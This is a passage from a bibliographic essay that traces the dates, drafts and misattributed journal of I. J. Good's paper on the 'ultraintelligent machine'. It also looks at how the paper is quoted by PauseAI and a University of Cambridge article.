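The argument no longer works without the definition at its beginning. A reader who hasn't seen that definition will take "ultraintelligent" to mean something like "extremely clever", and an extremely clever machine could still be a poor engineer. Good's "unquestionably" then seems unsupported, and his reasoning looks like a prophecy.

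The page's other quotations encourage the same reading. It quotes Alan Turing, the novelist Samuel Butler and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on machines taking control or holding supremacy, and puts Good straight after Butler. It identifies Good as a cryptologist who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, but doesn't name the paper or give its date. Alongside these quotations, his sentence reads as another warning, and most visitors will remember the part about keeping the machine under control.

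This is still a milder fault than leaving out the condition. Someone who saw only PauseAI's version would not know why Good expected an explosion, but nothing they learned about his view would contradict the printed text. They would know that he expected machines to far surpass human intelligence, and that he made the end of human invention depend on the machine being docile. An ellipsis before "an ultraintelligent machine" would have been enough to mark where the reason was cut.

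## Dates and journals given for the paper

PauseAI's page gives no date for Good's words. Most sources that do date them give 1965, but a blog post gives 1964, several online bibliographies give 1966, and Virginia Tech's repository gives 2005. A University of Cambridge article gives 1965 but the wrong journal.

Good supplied much of what anyone needs to sort this out. In the first footnote of the paper, Good lists two talks and two versions of the text. With the later dates added, the sequence is:

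| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | Good speaks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles. |
| January 1963 | He speaks in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering society, the IEEE, in New York. |
| April 1963 | He completes the first draft. |
| May 1964 | He completes the "slightly amended version" that went into print. |
| 1965 | Copyright date of *Advances in Computers*, volume 6. |
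| March 2005 | Virginia Tech issues its short reprint. |

### From two talks to a monograph

The January talk became a separate paper, which Good (2003) lists in *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". He describes the 1965 paper as a "much-expanded version" of it, and the page numbers support this, since the earlier paper has 12 pages and the 1965 paper has 58.

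The earlier title suits the sections on meaning and economy far better than the famous paragraph. Good had already described the intelligence explosion in a 1958 lecture, so he may well have mentioned it in the 1963 talk, but the title is no evidence that he did. Dating the famous paragraph to January 1963 is therefore a guess.

Good must have written at least one paragraph of Section 2 after that meeting, because his reply to Bowden mentions a remark by another speaker there. A few paragraphs later, he cites an estimate of the number of synapses on a neuron, which someone had given orally "at the recent IEEE meetings". The word "recent" is natural in a draft of April 1963 but would be odd in a text written in 1965, two years after the meeting.

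It is harder to tell what Good changed between the two versions. He may have added the unit he named after Keynes. He took his figure for Keynes's value from an article by Carter, which begins on page 290 of a journal's 1963 volume. If that page had not been published by April, and Good had not seen the article before it came out, then he added the reference during the revision, and perhaps the megakeynes with it.

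Someone could in good faith date the paper to 1962 or 1963, from the talks or the first draft, though neither year seems to have caught on. There is a better case for 1964, because Good finished writing that year, and a historian of the idea might even prefer it, but the paper was not published in 1964. The flyingpenguin post titled "Good 1964" reproduces the footnote, whose latest date is May 1964, and doesn't mention *Advances in Computers* or 1965. The blogger evidently took the last date in the footnote for the date of the paper.

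### Whether volume 6 came out in 1965 or 1966

Elsevier, which now sells Academic Press books, lists 1 January 1966 as the publication date of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Crossref, the registry where publishers record the details of their papers, also lists 1966. Reference managers often fetch those details automatically, so the year can get into a bibliography without anyone typing it or looking at the book.

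Pablo Stafforini's bibliography dates the paper to 1966. It probably took the year from the publisher's data, since its abstract is the publisher's summary, including the slip. Another large online bibliography also gives 1966, as does the short text for policy makers whose writer read Good's remark about science fiction as a warning.

The date of 1 January 1966 given for volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* is probably a placeholder. Elsevier's page for volume 7 gives the same date, and Academic Press is unlikely to have published two volumes of the series at once. A later copy of the volume 7 page still has 1 January in the heading but gives 28 October 1966 in the product details, so the January date apparently meant only that the volume came out some time in 1966. This is a reason to ignore the day given for volume 6, but it doesn't show that the year is wrong.

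Many more sources give 1965. That year appears in Good's own list, in dblp, and in the bibliography file for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Among library records, Texas A&M's catalogue has "©1965", and the Slovak University of Technology's entry for a printed copy, *Advances in Computers, Vol. 6* (1965), has New York, 1965. The Open Library entry, *Advances in computers* (1965), also has 1965.

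The overwhelming majority of these records give 1965, but they are not independent. Cataloguers normally take the year from the book itself. The Open Library entry has a note tracing its description to a record of the print version, and it has the same call number as the Texas A&M entry, so the two probably have a common origin. Good compiled his list in 2003 and may also have taken the year from the printed volume. Together, these sources may show little more than that the book has 1965 printed in it.

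The 1965 copyright notice is still fairly good evidence, because American law at the time required the notice in a book to give the year of publication. Academic Press must at least have expected to publish in 1965. But a publisher has to settle the notice before the book goes on sale, and a volume due in December can easily reach readers in January. The copyright page would then have 1965 and the publisher's records 1966, without anyone having made a mistake. Alternatively, someone entering old volumes into a database may have given volume 6 the same year as volume 7.

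Open Library lists the book's ISBN under 1965 and Crossref lists it under 1966, so the ISBN does not settle the year. ISBNs did not exist in either year, so whoever matched the number with a date did so later.

The numbers in Good's list don't help date the paper either. The paper is number 397, and number 398 is his book *The Estimation of Probabilities*, which MIT Press published in March 1965. But number 400 is a note he wrote in October 1963 and published in 1966, so he did not number his works in order of publication.

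It is uncertain whether readers had volume 6 before the end of 1965. A dated review, a library's accession stamp or the day of publication in the volume's copyright registration could settle this. The best year to cite is 1965, because it is the year printed in the book, but 1966 is not necessarily wrong.

### The reprint of 2005

Virginia Tech's repository record gives 5 March 2005 as the issue date, which is the date of the reprint. A note further down gives the source of the text as volume 6, ©1965, but software that builds a citation from the record may pick up only the issue date and produce "Good (2005)". The reprint can still be cited with the right year, as on the Chessprogramming wiki, which links to Virginia Tech's file and dates the paper 1965.

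The 2005 date could mislead readers about Good more than any of the others. He was alive that year, aged 88, so the date is not obviously impossible. The abstract in the repository record begins with the survival sentence, which Good had already corrected in his 1998 note. A reader who ordered the two documents by catalogue date would think that he had despaired in 1998 and regained hope seven years later.

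### How New Scientist came into it

*Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012), a University of Cambridge article about a proposed centre for studying risks to human survival, gives the wrong journal for Good's paper. It begins by stating that in 1965 Good "sat down and wrote a paper for New Scientist", but the title it then gives is that of his paper in *Advances in Computers*.

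Good did write for New Scientist, a British popular science magazine, in 1965. Good lists an article on the board game Go in January and another, "Logic of man and machine", on 15 April, which led to two letters, in May and August. Anyone who vaguely remembered Good publishing something about machines there that year would have been right.

The April article was a reply to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. Good went over the dispute again in an article of 1967, which an Italian journal later republished: Good (2003), in *Human and Machine Logic*. (A citation that gave only the later year would misdate this article too.)

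Lucas's argument starts with a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that nobody can prove from them. A computer that prints only what follows from the axioms will never print this statement, but a person who understands the construction and believes the axioms are consistent will accept it as true. Lucas concluded that the person can do something the machine can't.

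Good replied that Gödel's construction is a procedure that a computer can follow. A second computer could therefore produce the missing statement and "put the human operator out of job". (He had used nearly the same phrase about the reluctant machine in the science-fiction story.) Adding the statement to the axioms gives a stronger system with a missing statement of its own, which a program can also produce. The question is then how far people and programs can continue the series, even past infinitely many steps. Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could go as far as any person.

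In the 1967 article, Good also admitted a mistake in the New Scientist version. He had assumed that limited internal storage would stop a computer, or a person, from getting beyond a certain point in the series. Alan Tritter pointed out the error. A computer with an endless tape to write on needs only one bit of internal storage, although it would be intolerably slow.

*Human and Machine Logic* overlaps in subject with the longer paper. If Lucas was right, no machine can match a human mathematician in at least one intellectual activity, and nobody could ever build a machine that meets Good's definition of "ultraintelligent". Good was therefore defending a claim that the longer paper depends on. But he was arguing about what machines can do in principle, and *Human and Machine Logic* contains nothing about an intelligence explosion or keeping a machine under control.

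Toon distinguishes the two works, beginning with "Logic of Man and Machine" in New Scientist and then introducing the other paper by its own title. His article came out in 2016, so it can't be the source of the Cambridge mistake, but it shows how naturally the two come up together. A writer with both in their notes could easily have attached the magazine's name to the wrong title.

Another possible explanation is that someone vaguely remembered *The Scientist Speculates*, which Good edited in 1962, and connected "Speculations" with New Scientist. The Cambridge article cites no source for its statement, so both explanations are guesses. The first is more likely, because the year and the magazine both fit.

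The mistake has spread by copying, which was easy because the University of Cambridge published the article under a licence that allows other websites to reuse it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the article announced, has a copy on its website, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Afflictor and Innovation Toronto reproduce the same sentence. A reader who finds the statement on all four websites may think it well supported, although it comes from one writer.

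### The cost to readers

A reader who trusts the Cambridge article and looks through New Scientist for 1965 will find two pages about Gödel's theorem but not the title they wanted, and might reasonably suspect that somebody made up the quotation.

Citing the wrong journal also misleads readers about what kind of work the paper is. In a popular magazine, an opening sentence about the survival of man could pass for a journalist's hook. But Good called the work a "monograph" in his footnote, supplied more than a hundred references, and had a separate index to it duplicated. The volume's other chapters cover subjects such as number systems and digital training devices. Good's first sentence is just as bold in that setting, but it is harder to dismiss as a hook.

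"Sat down and wrote" also gets the timing wrong. Good worked on the paper on and off for at least nineteen months, from the first talk to the amended version, and finished before 1965 began. The University of Cambridge article goes on to link his prediction with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power about every two years, because Gordon Moore set it out "in the same year". Only the publication years match. Moore's article appeared in April 1965, eleven months after Good completed his amended version and two years after the first draft. Good therefore predicted great advances in miniaturization by 1980 without drawing on Moore's law.

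The disagreement between 1965 and 1966 does less harm to Good's meaning, but it makes citations harder to follow. Because "Good (1965)" and "Good (1966)" look like two works, a database that matches references by year may count them separately, which makes the paper seem less cited than it is, and an editor who combines two bibliographies may list it twice. A reader who has only "Good (1966)" can also end up at the wrong article, because that year Good published "The function of speculation in science exemplified by the subassembly theory of mind". It shares a theory with the 1965 paper, and both titles contain a form of the word "speculation".

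### A citation with both dates

Most citation styles have room for one year, and 1965 belongs there. The dates of writing can go in a note at the end, where software is unlikely to mistake them for the date of publication. A writer who quotes from the paper should also give the page. The 2005 reprint needs a mention only if the writer used that copy. A full reference would be:

> Good, I. J. (1965). "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine." In F. L. Alt and M. Rubinoff (eds.), *Advances in Computers*, vol. 6, pp. 31–88. New York: Academic Press. (First draft April 1963; amended May 1964.)
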